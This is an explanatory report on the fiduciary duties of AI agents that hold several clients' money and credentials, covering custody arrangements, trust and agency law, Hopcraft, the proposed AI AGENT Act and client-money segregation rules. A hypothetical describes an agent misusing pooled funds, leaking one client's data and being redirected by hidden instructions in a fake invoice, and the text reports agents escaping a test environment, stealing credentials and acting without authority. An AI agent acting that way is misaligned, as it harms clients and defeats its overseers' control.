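# Fiduciary duties of AI agents that hold money and data for several clients

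## What it means for an AI agent to hold other people's money and data

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal in several steps and acts in other systems along the way. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) contrasts it with a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next prompt. An agent calls outside tools, carries information from one task to the next and chooses its own actions once the user has set the goal. In 2026 brokers and money apps began to let agents trade shares, pay for purchases and move savings for ordinary customers. Some companies therefore run software with practical power over many people's property at once.

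People who hold money and data for others often owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Courts developed these duties for trustees, lawyers and company directors, and hardly any rules mention AI agents yet. Working out what clients can demand, and from whom, therefore starts with asking how far trust law, the law of agency and the regulations for firms that hold client assets apply when an AI agent holds the money and data.

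The client, called the principal in agency law, is the person or firm whose money or data the agent holds. The operator is the company that offers the agent to clients and runs it (Genasci Smith and colleagues write "deployer"), and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model. One company can be both operator and developer, but often they are separate companies. The savings app Plum, for instance, operates an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini models.

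Custody is the practical power to move, use or disclose assets or data that belong to someone else. Custody can be exclusive or shared. Infinite's *Stablecoin Custodial Agreement*, which covers digital tokens that track the value of a currency, gives a bank sole control of the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. The client can reach the tokens only by instructing the bank. An agent with a client's banking password also has custody, although the client can still log in and change the password.

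In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for a principal and can bind that principal to a deal. An AI agent is software, and whether software can owe duties is a separate question. Calling the person or firm a "legal agent" helps avoid confusing the two.

### Advising, acting on instruction and controlling

An adviser recommends a step and leaves the client to carry it out, while an agent with more authority can carry it out for the client. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sells these services as separate products. Coinbase Advisor gives recommendations inside the app, and Coinbase for Agents lets an agent trade and pay from the client's account. The budgeting app Cleo does both in a single conversation. Its Autopilot feature analyzes years of a client's transactions, draws up a plan and recommends a step, then moves the money into savings once the client confirms.

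That confirmation means the software is acting on instruction, but this boundary is less firm than it looks. Brokers also invite clients to give standing instructions, such as to buy $100 of a share every time its price drops 2% in a day. The client decides once, and the software may then trade for months.

An operator controls clients' money when it or its software can determine whether, when or to whom the money moves. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, draws this boundary from American money-transmission law, under which most states license firms that move other people's funds. On its reading, a tool that only executes payments the user has authorised, with no power to redirect, withhold or delay them, probably counts as technology only. A platform may need a licence, whatever the product is called, if it holds or shares the keys to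 a wallet, can override or pause payments, or pools users' money at any point. The software's autonomy matters much less. The paper acknowledges the awkward consequence that a power to stop suspicious payments, which protects clients, is also a power over their money. It describes the law as unsettled.

Operators can limit an agent's power over a client's money without removing it. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes tokens that work only for a limited time and purpose, and "AI wallets" that the client funds in advance and from which the agent may spend without asking again. A wallet holding 50 limits the client's loss to 50, but the agent still controls that money.

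### Three arrangements

**The agent acts inside the client's own account.** The American broker Robinhood opened its app to customers' agents on 27 May 2026. The client opens a dedicated account, and at the launch Robinhood (2026) promised that the agent would have access only to the funds in it. The agent can trade only with those funds, but it can view all of the client's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. By default, the client must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but the client can tell the agent to go ahead without asking. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, The Information reported, out of a customer base of 27.7 million.

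Here the agent does not mix one client's money with another's, and each client can disconnect it at any time. But Robinhood warns that any data a client shares with an outside AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms. One provider may serve thousands of Robinhood's customers. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes a Robinhood spokesperson as saying that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do.

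**The operator holds a pooled account and the agent directs it.** A pooled account is one bank account that contains many clients' money. *Payment Origination*, a guide by the American bank Column to one of its services, describes a single account held for the benefit of all of a company's customers, with a ledger that tracks each customer's transactions. Because the account has one balance and each client's share is a line in the ledger, a payment for the wrong client can go through as long as the pool covers it.

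Plum, which operates under British financial regulation, is the nearest current product. By default, money that a client pays in becomes e-money, a digital balance that the issuer must back with real funds. Plum says its outside issuer, Modulr, puts those funds in a segregated bank account together with the money of other Plum and Modulr customers. According to a notice to clients, Plum was due to start moving them in October 2026 to its own issuer, Plum Fintech Payments, which keeps client funds in safeguarded accounts at partner banks. With this move, the group that runs the app also takes over holding the money.

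Plum only partly fits the pattern. Its Automations feature draws money from the client's own bank under a standing permission. The launch announcement, carried in FF News' *Plum Unveils AI Tool Using Google's Gemini*, describes the Gemini-based assistant, Plum AI, as a "co-pilot" that offers plans and insights. An agent that sends payments out of the pool on its own judgement would go further than either.

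**The agent controls keys or tokens for many clients.** The money stays where it was, and the operator collects the means of access to it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* documents such a service for companies that build agents on Anthropic's platform. Each end user gets a vault that stores up to 20 credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act in an account). When the operator starts a session for a client, it names that client's vault, and the platform attaches the right token when the agent connects to an outside service.

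For one type of credential, the agent's workspace contains only a placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real secret as the request goes out. The agent can therefore use the secret but cannot reveal it. This protection is incomplete, because if a program exchanges the stored secret for a temporary token, that token comes back into the workspace in readable form.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with a key to the operator's workspace could use any vault there to start a session, so the operator's staff had custody as much as the software did. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ties each stored token more narrowly to the agent and user that obtained it. An agent usually presents the credentials that its user shared, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, so a bank takes it for the user and cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the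 user allowed.

### What a fiduciary is

A fiduciary (from the Latin *fiducia*, "trust") is someone who has undertaken to act for another person and must put that person's interests ahead of their own. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two explanations of why the law imposes this demanding standard on some people but lets ordinary traders pursue their own interests.

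One explanation of fiduciary duty, from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, rests on entrustment. A client who hands over money, or the power to act in their name, becomes vulnerable to the person who receives it, and the honesty that the law expects in an ordinary sale does not protect the client enough. Another explanation, from Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, treats the relationship as an incomplete contract, without appealing to morality. Clients hire an expert because they cannot say in advance what the right decision will be in each case, and watching every move would cost more than the service is worth. A broad duty of loyalty fills the gaps by letting a court ask afterwards whether the expert acted as a complete contract would have required. Experts give up some profitable opportunities under this rule and can be expected to charge for it.

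Both explanations fit an agent with custody rather well. Its clients depend on it, few of them read the terms, and it may make hundreds of small decisions that nobody reviews. But a good reason to impose a duty does not by itself create one. People in some roles, such as trustees and lawyers, are automatically fiduciaries. In other cases, a court looks at the facts, including whether one side presented itself as an expert and the other relied on it completely.

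The central obligation is the duty of loyalty, which requires a fiduciary to act for the client's benefit, without undisclosed conflicts or profits. The plainest breach is self-dealing, which means using power over a client's assets or data for one's own benefit. A fiduciary who serves several clients may also owe them a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman stress that the fiduciary need not treat clients equally, but must not let its own interest or favouritism influence how it weighs their interests against each other.

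### Trustee, agent and debtor

Three people can each hold 100 that a client thinks of as "my money" and stand in quite different legal positions.

A trustee legally owns the property it holds but must use it for the beneficiary. The beneficiary does not normally give day-to-day orders, and relies on the terms of the trust and the courts for protection. The trustee must keep the trust property separate from its own, and if the trustee becomes insolvent, its personal creditors in principle cannot take the trust property.

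A legal agent need not own anything. The relationship is defined by the principal's control. The principal gives instructions, the agent carries them out within its authority, and the principal can withdraw that authority. The agent also owes the principal loyalty. One firm can be both agent and trustee, such as a broker that takes a client's orders and also holds the client's shares on trust.

A debtor owns the 100 outright, may spend it, and owes the client an equal sum. An ordinary bank is a debtor to its depositors. Under Thread Bank's *Cleo Consumer Savings Account Agreement* (2025), Cleo's clients' savings go into a demand deposit account, so the bank can lend the money out as long as it repays clients on request. As a rule, it owes them no duty of loyalty. If a bank fails, its depositors have a claim for a sum of money rather than a right to particular notes or coins, though deposit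 insurance often reduces their loss. Plum tells its customers that their e-money, unlike a bank deposit, cannot be lent to someone else.

The same money can pass through all of these relationships. A client authorises an app to move it (agency), the app's operator receives it to hold for the client (trust, if the terms and the law make it one), and the operator pays it into a bank (debt). Any trust then applies to the bank's promise to repay. The safety of the client's money therefore depends on each of these relationships.

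### How data differs from money

Money is replaceable, so a client who loses 100 and receives a different 100 the next day has lost very little. A data leak can't be undone, because the person who read the file still knows what was in it. The client may also never notice the leak, since copying a file leaves the original where it was.

Credentials fall between money and data. A login is data, but it gives its holder power over money, and the client can change it, unlike a medical history. On Anthropic's platform, an operator can delete a stored credential, and running sessions then lose it. Deletion doesn't undo what someone has already read or spent using the credential.

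Using a client's money or data can also be wrongful when nothing goes missing. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client's case, which is a breach of loyalty under agency law whether or not the client suffers harm. Trust law is just as strict about a trustee who borrows trust money and repays it, but that account is short until the money is returned, whereas misusing data changes no balance. An agent that can read several of a person's accounts may also infer things the person never disclosed, such as illness or financial distress, from records it collected for other tasks.

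Ordinary product improvement raises the same issue in a milder form. Cleo, for example, uses aggregated results from its users to refine its recommendations for everyone. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose legislation that would require operators to get informed consent for any use of agent data beyond the client's own instructions. This requirement would cover far more than theft or leaks.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

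Suppose an operator runs one agent for three clients. The agent holds 100 for Ana, 200 for Ben and 100 for Chloe. The 400 is in a single pooled account, and only the operator's ledger shows each client's share. The agent also has the logins to each client's own bank account so it can collect money and pay bills.

The agent could pay one of Ben's bills with Ana's 100, and the payment would go through because the pool holds enough money. The operator could take 40 for its own wages, leaving 360 in the account against 400 in the ledger, too little to repay every client in full. A fake invoice addressed to Ben could contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to use Chloe's login, and Chloe's bank would see only a correct password. The agent could reveal details of Ana's spending in an answer to Ben without any money going missing. If Ben and Chloe both wanted the last units of an investment,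 the agent could serve Ben first because he pays higher fees. It could also steer all three clients into a fund that pays the operator a commission.

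## Who owes the duties: the software, its developer or its operator

If the agent pays Ben's bill with Ana's 100, Ana could try to claim against the software that made the payment, the developer that trained the model or the operator that offered the service. For decades, lawyers have debated the idea of suing software, and their reasons for doubting it help with the harder choice between developer and operator.

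### Could the software be a trustee?

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether the law should let an AI serve as a trustee. No program could do the job then, so he imagined how one might come to it. At first, the program places investment orders, pays beneficiaries and files tax returns for many simple trusts, while a human trustee reviews its work and makes the final decisions. Then the program becomes a better investor than human trustees. People who set up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice, and one human ends up signing papers for thousands of trusts while spending almost no time on any of them. Eventually, someone setting up a trust drops the human trustee, to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

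A trustee normally may not delegate the running of a trust to another person. Solum thought a trustee could probably still rely on a program to run it, partly because the terms of a trust can permit this and partly because a program is an instrument, not another person. On that reasoning, the human who signs the papers keeps the duty and is responsible for what the program does. An operator whose agent manages money for thousands of clients is in much the same position.

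A program could replace the human trustee only if the law accepted the program itself as a trustee. American trust law already accepts companies and governments as trustees, although humans run both. Solum considered two objections to accepting programs as well.

One objection to making a program a trustee is that it has no money to pay compensation and nobody can punish it. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, perhaps for a lower premium than a human trustee would pay. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court cannot jail a program. But Solum argued that if the point of punishment is deterrence, a program that cannot steal does not need to be deterred, which would be a reason to prefer it to a human. Theories of punishment based on what the wrongdoer deserves fit a program badly, as Solum admitted, but they may fit companies no better, and the law punishes companies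 anyway.

Later events have weakened this reply more than the rest of the essay. It assumes that a program cannot steal, though Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent one might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information from other AIs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who recount the incident, also cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. None of these agents was looking after clients' money, but an insurer or a court can no longer assume that a program will act honestly. Deterrence therefore still matters, and it can only work on a person or company with something to lose.

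The other objection is that a program could follow rules but not exercise judgment. Solum took an example from a standard summary of American trust law. A trust requires the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and a revolution then makes them worthless. A human trustee would see that the instruction no longer makes sense, but a program might keep buying. A trustee may also have to weigh beneficiaries' needs fairly against each other or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum suggested writing trust terms that avoid such decisions or pass them to a human, and added that human trustees often make them badly too. The models of 2026 handle unfamiliar situations far better than the expert systems of 1992, so this objection is now much weaker.

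Solum was cautious about AI trustees. The law lets anyone who may run a simple trust also run the most complicated one, so an AI would have to be competent to run any trust. A new category of limited trustee might save money, but Solum thought the law should exclude any program that could not deal with an unexpected lawsuit.

Naming a human as backup solves that problem, but one can then argue that the human is the real trustee. Solum rejected this argument where it rests on an idea of the essence of trusteeship, because legal concepts exist to serve practical purposes. For Ana, the practical purpose is to have a defendant who can appear in court, obey an order and pay.

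### When a company becomes a fiduciary

An operator that calls itself a technology company has not taken on a role, such as trustee, that automatically makes it a fiduciary, so a court would have to decide from its conduct whether it is one. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025) sets out how English judges do this.

The case concerned three people who bought cars on credit. Each dealer arranged the loan and received a commission from the lender. The customers either knew nothing of the commission or knew only that the lender might pay one. They sued the lenders, arguing that a dealer who finds a loan for someone owes that person loyalty in choosing it and that the lenders were liable for paying the commissions. The Court of Appeal largely agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision on 1 August 2025. One customer, Mr Johnson, still recovered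 a sum equal to the commission under consumer-credit legislation, because the size of the commission and the failure to disclose it helped make his relationship with the lender unfair.

Under the court's test, a person owes fiduciary duties if they take on responsibility for managing someone else's property or affairs and know, or ought to realise, that the other person expects undivided loyalty. A company can promise this expressly, or a court can infer the promise from the company's conduct. The test is objective, so a company may become a fiduciary without having thought about it.

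The court also held that a client's trust in a company does not by itself make the company a fiduciary, since people trust a plumber to do the job properly without making the plumber one. Nor is it enough that one side depends on the other. The judges treated vulnerability as a consequence of the fiduciary relationship, not its cause, whereas Tamar Frankel's explanation of fiduciary law starts from the vulnerability of the person who hands something over. Clients of an AI agent therefore cannot win simply by showing that they relied on it and had no means of checking its work.

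The lenders won on this point because the dealers had never owed the customers such loyalty. The dealers were plainly selling cars and had their own commercial interest in the sale. Arranging credit was a side service, and they had given no assurance that they would set that interest aside. An operator that sells its own investments through a chat window could use the same defence.

Anyone who held the clients' money would find it harder to deny owing them fiduciary duties. According to the court, people who take on "the custody and administration of property on behalf of others" are trustees in fact, even if nobody appointed them. The judges relied on older cases about people who had appointed themselves, including a man who managed land for a dead owner's unidentified heirs. An operator that keeps Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's 400 in its account and decides when to pay it out fits this description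 well. If it only stores the logins to their banks, the clients have a less obvious case, because the money stays with the banks. But the same line of cases also covers people who use an agent's powers without being appointed as one.

The operator's best answer would be its contract. Fiduciary duties must fit the terms on which the parties agreed to deal, and the court warned against changing a commercial bargain by reading such duties into it too readily. It cited *Walker v Corboy*, an Australian case about an agent who sold farm produce at market for many growers. The judges held that the agent owed the growers a debt and did not hold the proceeds on trust, giving weight to the licensing statute and the practicalities of selling for so many people at once. An operator that pools the money of thousands of clients could argue similarly, particularly if its terms describe each balance as a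 debt.

The judges accepted that someone can be a fiduciary for some activities and not for others. An operator might therefore owe Ben a duty of loyalty when it pays his bills but not when it sells him a premium subscription.

Under this test, the developer is usually the hardest of the three to hold to fiduciary duties. A company that supplies a model to an operator has typically never dealt with Ana or promised her anything, and it does not hold her money. A developer that also offers the agent to the public is an operator too, and the test applies to it in that role. *Hopcraft* does not bind American courts, but the judges in that case drew on Canadian and Australian decisions that take a similar approach.

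### Putting the duty on companies by statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that both the developer and the operator should owe a duty of loyalty. They reject placing the duty on the software for much the same reasons that troubled Solum. Software is not a legal person, so nobody could enforce the duty against it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment.

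They do not expect judges to impose the duty on companies either. In their account, a legal agency relationship exists only if the principal directly controls what the agent does, and the user of an AI agent has no such control over the company behind it. They use agency law as a template for the duty, but want Congress to create it. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs American workplace pension plans and makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

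The proposed duty would apply only while an agent under the company's control acts within the authority the user has given it. Congress would start with fields such as finance and healthcare, where professionals already owe duties to clients and patients. Companies would have to disclose business relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users to their own products against the users' interests, and limit what they do with users' data. They would also need the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want to require consent for every action, since an agent that always waits for approval is of little use.

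Genasci Smith and colleagues seem too pessimistic about judge-made law for agents with custody. American agency law generally looks for a right to control the agent, whether or not the principal uses it, and a client who can give an operator instructions and cancel its authority arguably has that right. Trust law does not require the client to have control. In *Hopcraft* the judges treated a person who takes charge of others' property as a trustee, and Ana could make that argument against the operator of a pooled account without waiting for Congress. She would have much more trouble with an agent that only recommends or books things for her, and Genasci Smith and colleagues rely mostly on examples of that kind.

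They also leave open how the developer and operator would share the duty. The condition that the agent be "under its control" helps to settle this, because a developer that licenses a model to hundreds of operators does not control how each one uses it. But the developer decides how the model responds to conflicting instructions, and it can change the model while the operator is using it. An operator may be unable to find out why its agent chose one payment over another. A developer can be liable for such faults without being a fiduciary. Solum noted that the manufacturer of a malfunctioning expert system may be liable under product-liability law, which concerns defects and does not require loyalty to the person harmed.

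Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards such as reasonable care, because programs do not have intentions as people do. The people and companies that use the programs would be responsible for them, and could not lower the standard by replacing a human with software. This approach suits fiduciary law quite well, because a judge can apply the rule on unauthorised profits without asking whether the software had any intent. In *Hopcraft* the court explained that a fiduciary must hand over any unauthorised profit, and that the only defence is the client's fully informed consent.

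Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that people usually keep human agents loyal through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement, and that these may fail with AI systems that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that computer scientists have worked hard on getting an agent to do what its user wants but have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders the agent deals with.

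Both points favour putting the duty on a company. The threat of damages may have no effect on a program, but it gives the operator a reason to pay for better monitoring and to choose a model that behaves well. A legal duty does not solve the technical problem of making the agent loyal, but it does determine who pays for failures in the meantime.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would write some of these duties into American federal law. His office argues that an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and was pending there when the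 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The proposed *AI AGENT Act of 2026* is mainly intended to promote competition. It would require large online platforms to give users' agents access on the same terms as the users themselves, and in return the agents would owe duties to the users. These duties are in subsection (g) of the June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Judging by Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the introduced version has the same main duties: to protect data, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions, keep records and take proper care.

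The draft covers only a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Robinhood has far fewer, so an agent that traded only inside Robinhood accounts would owe none of the duties. The agent's provider is whoever operates or offers it. This definition covers the operator but would exclude a developer that only supplies the model.

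The agent must take reasonable steps to keep the user's data private and secure, including data it obtains from other services on the user's behalf.

The draft bars the agent from managing the user's accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment. This wording is odd because the company behind the software, not the software itself, gains from a commission. A court or regulator would probably apply the clause to the provider, but the draft should name it. The clause is also weaker than ordinary fiduciary law, under which a fiduciary may not keep a secret profit even if the client loses nothing.

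The agent must also avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and respect the user's directions and reasonable expectations. Taken literally, the ban on foreseeable harm would stop an agent from buying shares, since anyone can foresee that their price may fall. The two requirements can also conflict when a client insists on a risky purchase.

The agent may collect, use and share data only as far as the service reasonably requires. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose. Genasci Smith and colleagues would permit other uses with the client's informed consent, but the draft would forbid secondary commercial uses even then.

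The duty of prudence requires the agent to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. Ayres and Balkin recommend this kind of objective standard. The draft does not specify whether the prudent person is a careful amateur or a professional money manager, and the difference could be large for an agent with custody of savings.

The agent must record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request, except any the user has told it to delete. A client who deletes an account's history may also delete the evidence of a breach.

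The agent may not pass the user's authority to another company, agent or AI system run by someone else unless the user has specifically agreed and can withdraw that agreement. The recipient must then owe the same duties. Many operators rent their models from a developer, so the rule's effect on them depends on what counts as passing on authority. Letting an outside agent make a payment counts, but sending a question to an outside model probably does not.

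Neither a contract nor any form of user consent can remove or limit these duties. Terms of service that contradict them do not count in deciding what the user could reasonably expect. This reverses the approach in *Hopcraft*, where the contract largely determines whether the duty exists. It would give clients firm protection against small print, but it would also rule out arrangements that an informed client might want, such as a cheaper service in exchange for data.

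The provider must take reasonable measures to make sure that its agents comply, but for enforcement the draft attributes violations to the provider only if they form a "pattern or practice". A single wrong payment from Ana's money, however large, would apparently not be enough. However, another subsection requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to set up a procedure for removing a provider from its register if one of the provider's agents has violated the duties. Anyone relying on the draft would need to know which provision prevails.

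The FTC would enforce the duties and have to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. Users could complain to the agency, but the draft gives them no right to sue for their own losses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the introduced bill also leaves open when an agent's deal binds the user and who bears the loss if the agent acts without authority.

For an agent that serves many clients, the draft's most serious gap is that every duty is owed to "the user", one person at a time. The draft has no rule about mixing Ana's money with Ben's, or about what the agent should do when helping Ben would hurt Chloe. An operator could comply with most of subsection (g) for each client separately and still keep all their money in one account with no plan for a shortfall. The omission is understandable, because Warner's staff wrote the bill for personal assistants that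 shop and manage accounts. But Ana's lawyer would have to base any claim about the pooled money on the general duties to prevent foreseeable harm and to be prudent.

### What already binds operators

Until Congress passes such a law, an operator's obligations depend on what it does with the money. An operator that controls clients' funds may need a state money-transmission licence, as Klungness and colleagues explain. The licence makes the operator answerable to a regulator but does not by itself make it a fiduciary.

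Giving investment advice can make an operator a fiduciary. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a business that advises others on securities for pay is generally an investment adviser, and American courts treat investment advisers as fiduciaries. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the larger advisers, an adviser has custody of a client's money if it can withdraw the money by instructing the bank or broker that holds it. An operator whose agent both picks investments and can move the cash may therefore be a fiduciary with custody, even if the money never passes through the operator's own account.

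The threshold for owing fiduciary duties is even lower for workplace pension money. The 1974 Act that Genasci Smith and colleagues take as their model also applies to anyone who exercises control over a pension plan's assets, to the extent of that control. An operator that ran an agent for such a plan could not avoid these duties by calling the agent a tool.

Outside these fields, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has done so against several AI companies, including DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that these cases concerned false advertising, not disloyal software. The FTC would find it easier to act against an operator that broke a promise to serve only its clients' interests than against one that had promised nothing, so cautious operators have a reason to promise very little.

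The same view appears in contracts. Robinhood states that customers alone are responsible for their agents, which reasonably describes its own arrangement. If software is an instrument of the person who uses it, that person here is the customer, who chooses an outside agent, connects it and decides how much money it can access, while the broker carries out the orders.

The same argument works badly for the operator of a pooled service. The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and can stop it at any moment, while the client sees only the result. If the agent is a tool, it is therefore the operator's tool. A clause that makes clients responsible for everything the agent does may still limit what they can recover, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to manage their money for them. A court applying *Hopcraft* would consider both the clause and the promise, along with how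 the service works in practice.

Clients often cannot rely on their banks for compensation. The American Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but it generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it and has not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's orders. If a client gives the operator her login and its agent pays the wrong bill, her bank can argue that the limit does not protect her. The bank cannot use its terms to remove any protection the Act does give her, because the Act makes such waivers ineffective.

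A fake invoice with hidden instructions makes the question harder, because Chloe gave the operator her login but a stranger prompted the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the existing rules on unauthorised payments only a partial analogy for such cases. If the bank refuses, Chloe is left with a claim against the operator, and whether the operator can recover from the developer depends largely on their contract. The firm advises companies that buy agents to settle liability, security, logging and incident reporting in that contract.

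## How clients' money is kept separate

If the operator goes bankrupt, Ana's claim against it is worth little. She is better off if she still owns her 100, because an owner can take her property back, while creditors share whatever is left. The usual way to preserve her ownership is segregation, which means holding clients' assets apart from the operator's own. Segregation involves legal steps, which determine whose money it is, and practical steps, which determine who can move it. The practical steps change most when the operator uses an AI agent.

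### What happens to a client's 100

If the operator holds Ana's 100 on trust, it is the legal owner and can open accounts and instruct the bank. Ana keeps the beneficial interest, which is the right to have the money used only for her. The contract or a statute must create this split. A separate bank account is good evidence of a trust, but it does not create one if the terms let the operator treat the money as its own.

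The operator then places the money with an outside bank, in an account whose name marks it as clients' money. It should also get the bank to confirm in writing that the bank has no claim on the balance. Banks can normally take what a customer owes them out of that customer's account. If the bank had lent the operator 150 for the operator's own business, and thought the clients' 400 belonged to the operator, it might take the 150 from there.

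The operator also tells the bank who may give orders on the account, such as two named employees or a program with an access key. The bank follows those orders and does not normally check whether a payment is for the right client. So although the account's name and the bank's letter protect Ana from the operator's creditors, they do very little to protect her from a dishonest employee or a malfunctioning agent.

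If the operator fails, an insolvency official collects the company's property and divides it among the creditors. Suppose the operator has 60 of its own, owes 300 to suppliers and staff, and has kept the clients' 400 intact on trust. The clients get all their money back, and the suppliers and staff share the 60, a fifth of what they are owed. If the 400 counts as the operator's property, 460 has to cover debts of 700, and Ana gets about 66 of her 100. The US Bankruptcy Code protects money held on trust by excluding from the bankrupt company's estate any beneficial interest that belongs to someone else. Ana may still wait months for her money, and the cost of returning it sometimes comes out of the clients' pool.

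### The rules for trustees and for agents

Most American states have enacted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. Its section 810, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property*, requires a trustee to keep adequate records, keep trust property separate from its own, and earmark that property, which means labelling it with its owner's name. As far as feasible, the trust's interest must also appear in records kept by someone other than the trustee or a beneficiary. A bank record naming the trust would satisfy this requirement, but an entry in the operator's own ledger would not.

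Section 810 relaxes the earmarking rule for pools by letting a trustee invest the property of two or more trusts together if the trustee's own records clearly show each trust's interest. An operator that held Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's money on separate trusts could therefore invest the 400 together, though each client's protection would then depend on an accurate ledger. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Record keeping and identification of trust property* lets the trustee "invest and administer" the trusts together, which suits an agent that mainly pays bills. Massachusetts has dropped the requirement for an outside record altogether, according to PocketLaw's *Recordkeeping and Identification of Trust Property*.

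Digital tokens are hard to earmark because a blockchain, the shared public record of who can spend which tokens, lists addresses and not names. CALI's *Treatment of Trust Property* quotes an older summary of trust law under which trustees were expected to register land and shares in their names "as trustee" but could hold bonds payable to whoever had the paper. By analogy, trustees are probably allowed to hold tokens too. An operator could come closer to earmarking them by giving each client a separate address and filing the list of addresses with an outside firm.

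Agency law is stricter about pooling clients' money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, bars a legal agent from using the principal's property for its own purposes or a third party's. Paying Ben's bill with Ana's money breaks this rule even if the operator gains nothing. Under section 8.12, the agent also must not make the principal's property look like its own or mix it with anyone else's, and must keep accounts and present them to the principal.

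"Anyone else" includes other clients, so an agent needs a client's agreement to pool investments, whereas a trustee with clear records may pool them by default. Agreement is enough because section 8.12 applies only as far as the parties have not agreed otherwise, and operators usually get it through their terms of service. But Ana's agreement to pooling does not allow the operator to spend her share on Ben. For that, the American Law Institute requires her consent, based on disclosure of the material facts, to a specific transaction or a type of transaction that she could expect.

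Some states punish mixing severely. A Georgia statute from 1863 gives the principal everything if an agent wilfully mixes its own goods with the principal's and nobody can separate them (PocketLaw, *Mingling Goods of Principal and Agent*). The statute refers to goods, so a court would not necessarily apply it to a bank balance.

These rules may also apply to an operator only by analogy. The Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code* (2005) excludes trusts used primarily for business, investment or commercial transactions, which could well include a pool run by a money app. Such operators have to rely on financial regulation for detailed instructions.

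### British client money and safeguarding rules

The main financial rules on segregation apply to a company because of the business it carries on, whether employees or software give the orders.

Chapter 7 of the client assets handbook (CASS), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires investment firms to put clients' money promptly into a client account at a bank or into an approved type of money-market fund. Before using a bank account, the firm must get the bank to sign a letter acknowledging that it cannot take the money to settle the firm's debts. The firm may place no more than 20% of client money with banks in its own corporate group.

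CASS 7 makes the firm a trustee, so a client does not have to prove that the firm intended to create a trust. This removes much of the argument about conduct and contract terms that a court would need to hear under *Hopcraft*. An investment firm also may not take outright ownership of a retail client's money as collateral.

CASS 15, which took effect on 7 May 2026, covers payment companies and issuers of e-money, the kind of balance that Plum's customers hold. The FCA had found that when such firms failed between early 2018 and mid-2023, an average of 65% of the money they owed clients was missing. Firms must now report to the FCA every month, keep a file that would help an insolvency official return the money quickly and, unless they hold very small sums, pay for a yearly audit. The older regulations underlying CASS 15 still require them to keep clients' funds in separate accounts or safe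 investments, or to cover them with insurance or a guarantee.

Clients of payment and e-money firms have a weaker legal position than clients of investment firms. The FCA proposed an automatic trust for them, similar to the one for investment firms' clients, but has put off a decision. For now, clients of a failed e-money firm are paid from the safeguarded funds before other creditors. The Court of Appeal held in 2022, in a case about the e-money firm ipagoo, that this priority does not amount to a trust. An operator's choice between the two kinds of licence therefore affects how well its clients' money is protected if it fails.

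### The American reserve formula and the futures buffer

Rule 15c3-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires stockbrokers to keep control of the shares that customers have fully paid for. A broker may lend one customer's idle cash to another customer, which the British rule does not allow, but may not use it to run its own business.

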